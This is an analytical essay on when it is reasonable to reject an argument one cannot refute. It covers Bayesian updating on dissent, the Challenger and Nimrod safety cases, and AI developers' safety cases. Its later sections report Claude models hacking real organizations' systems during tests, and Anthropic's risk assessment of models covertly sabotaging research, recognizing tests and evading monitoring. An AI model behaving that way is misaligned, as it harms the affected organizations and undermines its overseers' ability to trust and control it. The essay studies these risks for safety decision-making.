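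A reviewer who distrusts a safety case but can't find a flaw in it can check his distrust against his past decisions. He may have approved three earlier models on the principle that any model that passes certain tests is fit for release. If he now rejects a fourth that passed them all, he can abandon the principle and reopen the three approvals, or look for something about the fourth model that makes the tests less informative. If he will do neither, he should start to question his rejection of the fourth.

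Reflective equilibrium makes it harder to reject a conclusion and leave everything else unchanged, which is its main advantage over repeating Moore's reply. But two people who start from different beliefs can each become consistent and still disagree, as may have roughly happened to the participants in the 2024 collaboration on AI risk. Someone whose initial beliefs are mostly wrong may also end up with a consistent set of errors. Kelly doesn't advocate the method. He thinks the evidence for or against a philosophical theory consists of what people know, not whatever they are inclined to judge. By that standard, "an AI catastrophe is absurd" would count against Carlsmith's argument only if somebody knew it to be true.

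### Whether Moore's reply works for an unprecedented technology

Moore could see the pencil, but a person who finds an AI catastrophe absurd has to rely on generalizations, such as that machines do what people build them to do, that people notice and fix serious faults, and that predictions of doom fail. These are well supported, but the evidence comes from a world in which no machine could outplan the people running it. Carlsmith's first premise is that machines able to do so will become feasible. Someone who dismisses his argument with these generalizations assumes that they will still hold after that change, which is one of the points in dispute. The generalizations can justify starting with a low probability, but not the near certainty that makes Moore's reply so strong.

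Kelly explains how someone could rationally come to accept a theory they find incredible. Unlike most philosophers, scientists can make surprising predictions and check them. Suppose someone gives a theory a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the theory predicts an observation that would otherwise have a one-in-a-million chance of occurring. If the observation occurs, which the person can see without any sympathy for the theory, the theory's probability rises to about 99%. If the observation had an even chance of occurring anyway, the probability would only double, to about 1 in 5,000.

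Arguments about AI catastrophe are somewhere between philosophy and science in this respect. Nobody can safely wait to verify the conclusion, but some premises have consequences people can observe much earlier. For example, if Carlsmith's third premise is right, developers should keep finding that training fails to remove unintended power-seeking from their test systems. A dissenter who expects training to remove it easily can say so in advance and become less confident in their dissent if it doesn't.

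Moore's reply is much easier to use against a safety case for an existing model. Suppose the case concludes that a model won't encourage reckless decisions, but a tester saw it encourage one yesterday. The tester may not know whether the fault lies in the test questions, the scoring or the inference from them, but they can still be more certain of what they saw than of the whole argument.

A tester who has only a feeling of unease is in a weaker position, but may also be claiming less. If a safety case needs 99.9% confidence in its conclusion, a credible 1% doubt about one necessary premise is enough to show that it falls short. Calling a catastrophe absurd takes much stronger evidence. This difference comes from how strong the claims are, so it can be reversed. A small doubt is as damaging to an argument that catastrophe is 99% certain as it is to the safety case. A vague feeling of unease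 also does little to weaken a developer's claim that a new model is probably no worse than the last one.

Regression to normality can also mislead people about safety cases. A cluster thinker may accept "the new model is safe to release" without much scrutiny because it sounds like an ordinary conclusion. But if the model can do things that no earlier model could, there is no record of similar models to regress to, and the claim that it is safe needs as much support as any other claim about something new.

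### When rejection is reasonable

It can be reasonable to reject an argument without finding its flaw if the dissenter meets these conditions:

- Their doubts about the premises and the inference are large enough to account for their disbelief in the conclusion. Someone who is 98% sure of each of five premises in a valid argument has no room to call its conclusion absurd.
- Something other than dislike supports their verdict. It could be an observation, a skill they have practiced with good feedback, or a generalization that there is some reason to expect will still hold.
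- They claim no more than that support allows. "This hasn't convinced me" needs much less support than "this is false".
- They would treat an equally good argument for a conclusion they like in the same way. An engineer who ignores speculative arguments for catastrophe should also ignore speculative arguments that AI will soon cure every disease.

The dissenter may need help to see whether they meet the second condition. Karnofsky has noticed that intelligent cluster thinkers sometimes give a single unconvincing reason when asked to explain their view. He suspects that they are weighing many perspectives they can't easily list, and report whichever has the most weight. A reviewer who refutes that reason should ask what else the person considered before concluding that there was nothing else.

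Rejecting an argument in this way does not entitle anyone to stop reading. The critical review of Fantl's book points out that his principle seems to reward people for avoiding evidence. Fantl accepts that someone who heard many historians testify that George Washington was not the first US president would no longer know that he was the first. According to the review, it follows that someone who knows this testimony is about to air on television should change the channel. The reviewer calls this "ostrich epistemology". It would be a bad rule for someone reviewing a safety case, whose job is to find out whether they are mistaken.

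The dissenter should keep looking for the flaw, or ask people who are better at finding it. They can follow Moore's example and name the premise they most suspect, even if their verdict doesn't depend on it, to give others a place to start. They should also say what would change their mind. A good explanation shows both where the argument fails and why it looked sound, as the hidden division by zero does in the proof that 2 = 1.

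If nobody finds a flaw, that should gradually count against the dissenter. Suppose an argument has a 50% chance of being sound, and an expert would have an 80% chance of spotting a flaw if there were one. If the expert finds nothing, the probability that the argument is sound rises to 83%. If a second, equally capable expert independently finds nothing, it rises to 96%. A dissenter who first said "someone will find the mistake" should be much less comfortable saying it by then.

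## Calculating how far a dissent should move the estimate

A dissent changes the probability that an argument is flawed, but anyone acting on the argument usually needs the probability of harm. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) gives a formula that connects the two. The paper discusses scientific reports that assign a tiny probability to a catastrophe, such as a particle accelerator accident that destroys the Earth.

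### The chance that the argument is wrong

Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Its authors may have made a mistake that nobody has noticed, so their figure is really the probability of catastrophe if their argument is sound. The total has two parts:

*total risk = (risk if the argument is sound × chance that it is sound) + (risk if it is flawed × chance that it is flawed)*

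The fallback risk is the risk estimate people must use if the argument is flawed. It is rarely 100%, since the argument's conclusion may still be true.

In one of their examples, Ord and colleagues suppose that the report looks very solid and has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that the chance of a catastrophe if it is flawed is also one in a thousand. The possibility of a flaw therefore adds a risk of one in a million to the report's own estimate of one in a billion. The total is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. If a refined calculation lowered the report's figure to one in a trillion, readers would have almost no reason to feel safer.

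The second part dominates only because the first is so small. If the report's estimate had been 10%, the same chance of a mistake would have made almost no difference. Because one in a billion is so close to zero, nearly any other figure would be higher. With most estimates, a mistake could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower.

Ord and colleagues also discuss a real report on whether the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State could create a clump of "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth into strange matter. Physicists put the probability below two in a billion per year of operation, in a paper that needed about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the risk they calculated.

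The argument did turn out to have a gap. It relied partly on the Earth not having been destroyed by natural collisions in space, but nobody would be here to notice if it had been, so our survival is weaker evidence than it seems. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, five years after the collider started running. Their corrected estimate was even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year.

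To estimate the chance of a flaw, Ord and colleagues suggest considering theory, model and calculations separately. The 1954 nuclear test Castle Bravo yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. The designers understood the theory, but their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. In an AI safety case, a bug in the scoring software would be a calculation error, and tests that don't resemble real use would be a fault in the model. A dissenter who can't name the flaw may still be able to say which of the three they distrust.

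### A dissent from a safety case

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a trial safety case for a coding agent at a company it calls RobotCorp. The top claim is that the agent has less than a one in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months.

Suppose another safety case puts the risk at exactly 0.01%. All the other inputs in this example are invented for illustration. The case has a 5% chance of being flawed, and the risk if it is flawed is 1%. The total risk is then:

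*(0.01% × 0.95) + (1% × 0.05) ≈ 0.06%*

This is six times the figure in the safety case, although nobody has objected yet.

Now an experienced tester reads the case and feels that it is wrong. Suppose this tester objects to 60% of flawed cases and 20% of sound ones, which makes an objection three times as likely when a case is flawed. In 1,000 cases like this one, 50 would be flawed and 950 sound. The tester would object to 30 of the flawed cases and 190 of the sound ones, so 30 of the 220 objections would be right. The chance of a flaw has risen from 5% to about 14%, and the total risk is now:

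*(0.01% × 0.864) + (1% × 0.136) ≈ 0.145%*

The tester is still probably wrong, because 86% of objections like this one are to sound cases. But the risk has more than doubled.

The shortcut is to multiply the odds of a flaw by the likelihood ratio. The odds start at 5 to 95, and a ratio of three raises them to 15 to 95, a probability of about 14%.

### Several dissenters, and reviewers who don't object

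If a second tester with the same record judges the case independently and also objects, the odds of a flaw triple again. Of the cases the first tester objected to, the second would object to 18 of the 30 flawed ones and 38 of the 190 sound ones. That makes the chance of a flaw 32% and the total risk about 0.33%.

Independence means that once we know whether a case is flawed, learning that one tester objected doesn't change the chance that the other will. Two people who have read the same alarming transcript aren't independent. Suppose that when the first tester objects, the second also objects 90% of the time if the case is flawed and 80% of the time if it is sound. The second objection then raises the chance of a flaw only from 14% to 15%, and the total risk to 0.16%. If the second tester just repeats the first one's view, the second objection doesn't change the estimate.

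*Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) applies the same reasoning to evidence in favor of a system. Once a system has passed one set of tests, further passes on similar tests are unsurprising and add little confidence. A different method, such as analyzing the code without running it, can add much more. Likewise, a reviewer who wants a second opinion on a tester's unease should ask someone who works from different material, such as usage logs instead of conversations.

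An objection from a reviewer who objects to 90% of flawed cases is weak evidence if they also object to 80% of sound ones. The likelihood ratio is 1.125, so an objection raises the total risk only from about 0.06% to 0.065%. This reviewer's approval would be more informative. They approve 10% of flawed cases and 20% of sound ones, so their approval halves the odds of a flaw.

Approval from a capable reviewer lowers the estimate even more. If someone who objects to 80% of flawed cases and only 10% of sound ones found nothing wrong, the total risk would fall to about 0.02%.

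| What happens (illustrative inputs) | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a flaw | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has reviewed the case | – | 5% | 0.06% |
| A habitual objector objects | 1.125 | 5.6% | 0.065% |
| One tester objects | 3 | 14% | 0.145% |
| Two testers with a shared source object | 3.4 | 15% | 0.16% |
| Two independent testers object | 9 | 32% | 0.33% |
| A capable reviewer finds nothing wrong | 0.22 | 1.2% | 0.02% |

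Silence is evidence only if the reviewer examined the case and would have spoken up about a flaw. The likelihood ratio for an objection isn't enough to determine how much silence should count. Someone who objects to 3% of flawed cases and 1% of sound ones has a ratio of three, like the first tester, but their silence means almost nothing because they rarely object to any case.

### A dissent from an argument for catastrophe

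The same formula works for an argument that AI is likely to cause a catastrophe. Suppose, again only for illustration, that the risk is 30% if the argument is sound and 1% if it isn't, and that the argument has a 50% chance of being sound. The total risk is then 15.5%. A dissent with a likelihood ratio of three raises the chance of a flaw from 50% to 75%, which cuts the total risk to about 8%.

Doubt about an argument always moves the estimate toward the fallback risk. This raises the estimate in the safety case, where the fallback risk is higher than the figure the argument supports, and reduces it in the catastrophe argument, where the fallback risk is lower.

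The dissent also has a much larger proportional effect on a very small risk. If the catastrophe argument had the same 5% chance of a flaw as the safety case, the dissent would lower the risk from 28.6% to 26.0%, a fall of less than a tenth, whereas it multiplied the risk in the safety case by about 2.4. The risk in the safety case rises so much because most of it comes from the possibility of a flaw, which the dissent makes nearly three times as likely. In the catastrophe argument, most of the risk comes from the possibility that the argument is sound, and the dissent lowers that only from 95% to 86%. An unexplained doubt therefore has a large effect on a catastrophe argument only if the argument already had a substantial chance of a flaw.

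How far a dissent should move an estimate depends on the estimate's size, regardless of whether the argument is for safety or danger. Ord and colleagues note that a possible flaw affects extremely high estimates of risk as it does extremely low ones, since a small chance of a flaw could multiply a tiny chance of survival many times.

A second independent dissenter would reduce the risk from 8% to about 4%, and a third to about 2%, but no number of dissenters could take it below the fallback risk of 1%. Finding a hole in the argument is therefore not enough to justify an estimate of 0.1%, which also requires a reason to put the risk that low without considering the argument at all.

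### The chance of a flaw in a long safety case

A 5% chance of a flaw means 95% confidence in the argument, which would require about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven independent components that Barrett and colleagues examined. Their example concerns a new kind of cyberattack that uses an AI system. Three of the components are claims that the company would detect the attack within a day, update its safety case within five days, and take the system offline within one more. The other four are an assumption behind each claim and one behind the step that combines the claims.

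If confidence in each component were 95%, confidence in the whole would be only 70%. In the illustrative safety case, a 30% chance of a flaw would bring the total risk to 0.31%, nearly the level that two independent dissents produced.

Barrett and colleagues tried two ways of combining the components. One multiplies the confidence in each, which assumes independence. The other adds up the doubts, which gives a minimum level of confidence however the components are related. The required confidence is nearly the same, at 99.27% and 99.29%. But with lower confidence levels, chosen only as an example, multiplying gave about 20% and adding the doubts gave zero. Both methods also penalize thoroughness, because writing down another necessary claim lowers the total even if the argument already depended on it.

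Bloomfield and Rushby had proposed both methods, but in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025) they no longer recommend either for general use and instead choose the calculation according to how the claims work together. In the cyberattack example, each step depends on the one before, and the claims already account for this, so multiplying gives the exact answer.

A second line of argument can raise confidence a lot, because the doubts multiply when two independent methods support the same claim. Suppose testing gives 95% confidence that a program is free of some fault, and an independent analysis of the code gives 90%. The doubts are 5% and 10%, which multiply to 0.5%, so confidence rises to 99.5%.

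Their next step is less convincing. They suppose that the team is only 90% sure the two methods are independent, and multiply again to get 89.5%, which is lower than the 95% the team had from testing alone. If the methods turn out not to be independent, the team still has its test results, so its confidence should be at least (0.9 × 99.5%) + (0.1 × 95%), or about 99%. Simply multiplying by 90% assumes that the team would have no confidence at all if the methods were not independent.

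### Whether to put numbers on confidence

Many safety engineers distrust all such calculations. In a study for NASA, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve methods and found examples of implausible results from nine of them.

One test used a published example adapted to include 21 hazards. Making the evidence about one hazard almost worthless lowered the overall safety score only from 0.80 to 0.77, which was still acceptable under that method. When 19 of the other hazards were then described as a single hazard, the score dropped to 0.08, although the system and the evidence about it had not changed. In another method, cutting confidence in the completeness of the hazard list from 99.9% to 0.1% lowered confidence in the system's safety only from 90% to 86%.

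Graydon and Holloway also found no trustworthy source for the numbers people have to enter. They warn that people may trust precise-looking results more than they should, and conclude that nobody should rely on these methods to approve a critical system without strong evidence that the methods work.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the counterexamples don't affect their approach, because they calculate confidence only after reviewers have found the argument logically sound and dealt with its defeaters. Reviewers would reject an argument with one nearly worthless piece of evidence before anyone calculated confidence in it. This is a good answer to the most extreme examples, but it doesn't meet the demand for validation. They offer no evidence that people can estimate the inputs accurately, and they describe the probabilities in one of their examples as "plucked from the air".

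Bloomfield and Rushby had already argued that no single measurement can capture confidence in a safety case, and that probabilities are mainly useful for less critical systems and for assessing leftover doubts. In their 2024 paper, they add that the absolute values mean little and should be used to compare arguments or parts of an argument. On that view, the rise from 0.06% to 0.145% is informative, even though 0.145% is not a measurement of risk.

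The formula for argument failure is also part of this dispute. Bloomfield and Rushby include it in their 2025 report as the "chain of confidence" and recommend it for exploring how much harm a mistaken argument could do. They also allow a safety case to record a "nonspecific" concern, which nobody can trace to a particular step, and to give a probability that the concern will turn out not to matter. An intuitive dissent can therefore enter the calculation if someone justifies that probability.

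Both verbal and numerical estimates can mislead. Bloomfield and Rushby mention the Bay of Pigs invasion, before which officials interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently. They also mention the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers had serious concerns about how its rubber seals would behave in the cold but could not express them as a probability, and managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the risk.

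*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that we have to use rough and disputed probabilities when doing nothing is itself one of the choices. That seems right. A manager who refuses to estimate a likelihood ratio and launches anyway is treating the dissent as if its ratio were close to one, without having to defend that figure.

The formula follows from the rules of probability, so the dispute is about the inputs. Ord and colleagues concede that people are very unlikely to obtain accurate values, but argue that even crude ones change how we should read a claim of tiny risk. They apply the same reasoning to their own paper. If there were a 90% chance that they were wrong and that people should take the report's one in a billion at face value, the total risk would still be about one in ten million, a hundred times that figure.

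Trying different inputs also shows which ones matter. In the illustrative safety case, changing the dissenter's likelihood ratio from two to five raises the total risk from 0.10% to 0.22%. Changing the fallback risk from 0.1% to 10% raises the total from 0.02% to 1.4%. A team would probably do better to discuss what could happen if the tester is right than to argue about how good the tester is.

### Errors to avoid

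A manager can easily count one doubt twice. Suppose the manager hears about the tester's unease, raises the chance of a flaw from 5% to 14%, and later applies the likelihood ratio of three to that 14%. The result is 32%, as if a second independent tester had objected. The manager can avoid this by estimating the chance of a flaw before hearing the dissent.

A listener who has already lowered the probability of a premise because of a doubt should not also raise the chance of a flaw because of that doubt. If an investigation later turns the dissent into a specific objection, the listener should use the investigation's result instead of the likelihood ratio. Once the team confirms a flaw in the safety case, the total risk is the fallback risk of 1%.

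Another mistake is to choose the likelihood ratio after the person has objected. If a company's limit for total risk is 0.1%, the illustrative safety case stays under it only when the ratio is below about 1.9. Nobody can tell a ratio of 1.5 from a ratio of 3 just by thinking about a colleague, so a manager who wants to launch will tend to settle on 1.5. It is better to write down, before the review begins, what percentage of flawed cases this person would object to and what percentage of sound ones.

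*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends a similar precaution for whole safety cases. It suggests that reviewers decide which parts are weakest, and how serious the remaining risks are, before they read the developer's assessment.

Past verdicts are a better source for the ratio, but a small record makes the ratio unstable. A tester who objected to four of five bad releases and two of 35 good ones has a ratio of 14. If one verdict in each group had gone the other way, for three of five and three of 35, the ratio would be seven. A reviewer with so little data should use a range of ratios and check whether the total risk changes enough across it to matter.

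The fallback risk, meaning the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed, is the easiest input to neglect because it can't be derived from the argument itself. Ord and colleagues use the example of the Large Hadron Collider, which some people feared would create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. They suppose that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths and that the safety argument has only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed. With 6.5 billion lives at stake, the fallback risk would then have to be below 0.15%. They consider it overly bold to assume a figure that low without a substantial argument, and the safety report did not provide one.

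Support for a fallback risk has to come from somewhere else, such as the record of similar systems. If each deployment had at least a 1% chance of causing serious harm, the chance of 300 independent deployments all avoiding it would be at most about 5%. A record like that would support the 1% in the illustrative safety case, though less well if the new model can do things the earlier ones couldn't. The dissent may also be a reason to raise the fallback risk if the tester tends to notice dangerous faults and overlook harmless ones.

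A second argument can also support a low fallback risk. Ord and colleagues give as a good example a 2008 analysis of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider, although it did not settle their doubts about the collider. Its first argument was that any black holes would decay rapidly. The second was that if they didn't decay, they could be dangerous only if they also shed their electric charge, which current physics suggests they couldn't do. The third was that if they could do that too, black holes able to consume the Earth quickly would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Each argument matters only if the previous ones fail. An AI developer could similarly argue that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and that if it does have the ability, monitoring would catch the model using it. But the second argument lowers the fallback risk only if it would still hold despite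 the mistake in the first. If the developer has underestimated how well the model can hide what it is doing, both arguments may fail.

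## Deciding while the disagreement remains

A manager can accept every number in a calculation about a dissent and still not know whether to release the system, because the calculation gives only the probability of harm. The decision also depends on the downsides of each choice, who would bear them, and whether waiting would accomplish anything.

People who disagree about the size of a risk can still agree on what to do if they separate their estimates from the decision. If a tester puts the risk at 1%, a developer puts it at 0.2%, and both think a delay is worthwhile above 0.1%, they should both vote to wait. A dissent can also be good evidence without changing the decision. In the illustrative argument for an AI catastrophe, one dissent lowered the estimated risk from 15.5% to about 8%, but a government willing to pay for a precaution at any risk above 1% should pay for it at either estimate.

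### When a delay pays for itself

Suppose that delaying a release costs $10 million and a failure would cost $10 billion. A delay that removes the risk pays for itself if

*probability of failure × $10 billion > $10 million*

which is true whenever the probability is above 0.1%. The illustrative safety case had a total risk of 0.06% before anyone objected and 0.145% after an experienced tester did. The expected loss therefore rises from $6 million to $14.5 million, and the dissent changes the right decision from releasing to waiting, although the tester is still probably wrong.

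But waiting reduces the risk only if somebody finds the flaw and fixes it, and even a sound case leaves a risk of 0.01%. An investigation certain to find any flaw would save $13.5 million on average. One that finds the flaw only half the time would save about $6.8 million, which is less than the delay costs. The investigation needs about a 74% chance of finding an existing flaw to break even.

Investigators can easily miss things. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases in which the company's Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems. The search found three cases, but it had left out some transcripts, and a fourth case turned up in August while staff were assembling material for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others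 as serious.

A cheaper response may do better than a full delay. The table compares five responses to the tester's dissent, using invented costs and success rates. It assumes that fixing a flaw costs nothing extra and brings the risk back to 0.01%, and that harm is proportional to the number of users.

| Response | Immediate cost | Expected loss remaining | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | $0 | $14.5 million | $14.5 million |
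| Delay; investigation always finds the flaw | $10 million | $1.0 million | $11.0 million |
| Delay; investigation finds it half the time | $10 million | $7.8 million | $17.8 million |
| One-week test that finds it 30% of the time | $1 million | $10.5 million | $11.5 million |
| Release to 5% of users first, which reveals it 60% of the time | $1 million | $6.8 million | $7.8 million |

Starting with a small release is the best option here, but only because of the assumption about users. If the danger is that the model copies itself to an outside computer, one user may be enough for that to happen. The one-week test is worth doing even though it usually misses the flaw. If it finds nothing, the chance of a flaw falls to about 10%, and even a perfect $10 million investigation would then save slightly less than it costs.

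The threshold also depends on whose losses count. If the company pays only $1 billion of the damage and other people bear the rest, its own break-even risk is 1%, ten times society's. A manager who counts only the company's losses would release the system immediately, and the arithmetic would seem to support that decision. Comparing average losses can also understate the case for caution, since a company that could afford many $10 million delays might not survive one $10 billion failure.

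### The Challenger launch decision

On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch *Challenger* the next morning. The forecast was for a night well below freezing, and the engineers feared that the cold would stiffen the rubber O-rings between booster segments, so that they would not seal the joints quickly enough to hold back hot gas. Thiokol recommended against launching with the rings below 53°F, their temperature on the coldest earlier flight, and expected them to be at about 30°F.

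The engineers had some evidence. Gas had leaked past O-rings on the 53°F flight, and Roger Boisjoly had seen a lot of black soot behind the seals when he inspected the boosters afterwards. In a bench test at 50°F, a compressed ring had not sprung back to restore contact within ten minutes. But gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F, and test motors had fired at around 50°F without leaking. Boisjoly thought the soot from the colder flight was much worse, but he could not quantify his concern when NASA managers asked him to. He later testified that he had told them only that the cold was "away from goodness in the current data base".

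Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center criticized the recommendation. One of them, Lawrence Mulloy, asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's staff left the call to confer, and a senior manager told Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then agreed to recommend launching, though the engineers were still opposed. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people aboard.

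Lund and Boisjoly both told the Rogers Commission, which President Reagan appointed to investigate, that the burden of proof had shifted. At earlier reviews, Thiokol had to show that its boosters were ready to fly. That night, Lund testified, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", which the engineers could not do. Inconclusive data, which would usually have been a reason to wait, therefore counted as a reason to launch.

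Better evidence was available in the flight records. The discussion had concentrated on flights with damaged O-rings, which showed no clear pattern. In its *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986), the commission added the undamaged flights. All four flights at 63°F or below had O-ring damage, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage is about 1 in 300. (That overstates the evidence a little, because the commission knew where to look.)

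In *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989), the statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley used data from the earlier flights to estimate the probability of a catastrophic O-ring failure at 13% or more at 31°F and about 2% at 60°F. By those estimates, waiting for a warmer day would have been worthwhile even if the delay were a tenth as bad as losing the shuttle and its crew. The estimate for 31°F relies on extending a curve far below the temperature of the coldest earlier flight, but a delay of a few days would still have been worthwhile if the true figure were a quarter as high.

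Scholars disagree about how much the engineers could have done. Edward Tufte, an expert on presenting data, argued in *Visual Explanations* (1997) that one good chart of damage against temperature would have made the danger obvious. Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues replied in *Representation and Misrepresentation* (2002) that the engineers did not have all the temperatures Tufte wanted them to plot, and that his own chart mixed air temperatures with O-ring temperatures. The reply is persuasive about what the engineers could have charted that evening. Still, simply asking what had happened on the other flights might have led someone to get the missing figures before launch.

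The commission concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed itself at Marshall's urging, against its engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer. The sociologist Diane Vaughan disagreed in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), arguing that the managers had not knowingly gambled or broken NASA's rules. Over several years, engineers and managers had examined O-ring damage after each flight and judged it acceptable, a process Vaughan called the "normalization of deviance". NASA's rules for flight reviews required quantitative arguments, and by that standard the engineers' case was weak. One Marshall manager had said he was appalled by the recommendation, but that he would not launch against it.

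The commission's account better explains why Thiokol changed its answer in one evening, since the remarks about April and the management hat are hard to read as neutral requests for data. Vaughan's account better explains why experienced people found the original answer weak. If she is right, replacing the managers would not have been enough, because others could have followed the same rules and reached the same result.

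A fixed demand for numbers also excluded useful evidence about the dissenters. Vaughan notes that Thiokol had never before recommended against a launch. The contractor also had strong commercial reasons to approve this one, so its objection deserved a high likelihood ratio. The officials with final authority could not consider the objection because, the commission found, they did not know about Thiokol's original recommendation or its engineers' continuing opposition.

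### The Nimrod and the belief that it was safe anyway

People can also discount a danger while producing a formal safety case. On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refueling in midair, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that escaped fuel had probably reached a very hot air duct. The design features that made this possible dated from 1969, 1979 and the 1980s.

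BAE Systems had completed a safety case for the aircraft with the Ministry of Defence only about a year before the accident, to find hazards of this kind. Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified". He found that it had not made this clear to its customer, and officials signed the work off anyway.

Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who already believed the aircraft was safe treated the safety case as paperwork, and saw an open hazard as an unfinished form rather than a possible cause of fire. Even after a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod in November 2004, no one reconsidered the safety case as a whole.

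The 30-year record was evidence, and a reviewer would have been right to base a low initial estimate of the risk on it. The error was to also use it as a reason to skip the search that could have corrected that estimate. Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases" to encourage their authors to look for danger instead of defending a conclusion. A new name alone seems unlikely to achieve much. Requiring someone other than the author to close each hazard would be harder to treat as a formality.

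AI companies could make the same mistake with a much shorter track record. A long list of unresolved doubts in a safety case does not show that a model is dangerous, but the fact that the last three models were fine doesn't resolve any of those doubts.

### The false alarms nobody remembers

*Challenger*, like the GPT-4o update, is famous because the dissenters were right. Neither case gives much information about how often such warnings are correct.

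The same launch also involved a mistaken warning. NASA had planned to launch *Challenger* on Sunday, January 26, but called it off the evening before because forecasters expected bad weather. The weather on Sunday morning turned out fine. Other problems prevented a launch on Monday, and by Tuesday the cold had arrived. So an unnecessary precaution helped move the launch to the day the O-rings failed. Few people cite this as a lesson about excessive caution, and it would be a poor one, since nobody could have foreseen the consequence. But citing it would be no more selective than citing only the warning that proved right.

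Knowing the result also distorts how people judge a decision. Baron and Hershey's *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988) reports that volunteers who read about medical decisions and gambles rated the same decision as worse when it had turned out badly. A reviewer who wants to learn from *Challenger* should ask what the managers ought to have done given a 13% risk, and should give the same answer as if the shuttle had landed safely.

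Direct evidence about false alarms is much easier to find for public warnings than for dissent inside companies. Roughly three in four US tornado warnings have been false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Simmons and Sutter compared places with different false-alarm rates. Where the rate was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people than otherwise expected, presumably because residents had learned to ignore warnings. These numbers don't apply to a tester's unease, because forecasters issue warnings to the public by set procedures, but managers will probably also stop listening if every release produces an objection and a delay.

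A company can work out how many false alarms it should tolerate. In the illustrative safety case, a flaw adds $99 million to the expected loss. A $10 million delay for an investigation that finds every flaw is worthwhile if at least one objection in ten is right, so the company should accept about nine false alarms for every real flaw. If the investigation finds only half the flaws, at least two objections in ten have to be right. The tester in the example is right about 14% of the time, so the delay is worthwhile with the perfect investigation but not with the weaker one.

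Companies could learn how often their own staff's objections prove right by recording the objections they overruled as well as those they accepted. The overruled ones are more informative because the system is then released and users find out what it does. However, a company has the least reason to keep those records once a release has gone well.

### Anthropic's change from "very low" to "low"

Anthropic changed a risk rating in August 2026 mainly because of a general doubt. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers models the company had by July 15, including an unreleased one it calls Model 2. One section concerns misalignment in high-stakes settings, where a model working inside an organization might deliberately tamper with the organization's systems or decisions and so lead to serious harm later, for example by altering the results of safety research.

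Earlier assessments had rated similar risks slightly lower. In the spring, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) still rated the risk from its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, as very low, but higher than before. The August report raised the rating to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents.

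Those incidents are hard to fit into the argument. All four of Anthropic's known cases happened during tests in which Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Nobody had shown that Claude intended a catastrophe, and the report does not treat cyberattacks as one of its main threats. But the incidents showed that a model could do something serious in a setting Anthropic thought it controlled, without anyone noticing at the time.

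The report's argument consists of eight claims, including that the models probably cannot act covertly to any great extent, that severe misalignment across many situations would probably have been noticed, that the company would probably limit the harm from other kinds of misalignment, and that its list of threats is adequate. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes Anthropic's reasoning for the overall rating. Anthropic thought the claims still supported "very low" for the risks they covered, but chose "low" out of caution because its uncertainty had increased. The hacking of the AI company Hugging Face after failures at OpenAI had also weakened its confidence in one narrower argument, based on experiments that deliberately trained models to misbehave. The company mostly left the individual claims unchanged and adjusted the overall rating.

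This is a reasonable way to handle a doubt that nobody can tie to a single step, because it counts the doubt exactly once. The report also lists four specific worries that anyone who shares the general doubt can start with: models may be better at acting covertly than Anthropic believes, may change suddenly in ability or inclination as they grow, may recognize tests more often than Anthropic thinks, and may have harmful behaviors that appear only in circumstances nobody has tested.

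The adjustment would be more useful if the ratings had definite meanings. Mowshowitz points out that "very low", "low" and "medium" seem to have no strict definition. If "very low" meant 0.06% and "low" meant 0.145%, the change would cross the threshold in the earlier example. If both were far below any threshold that mattered, the change would affect no decision. Readers can't tell which case is closer to the truth, so they learn the direction of the change but not what Anthropic should do differently.

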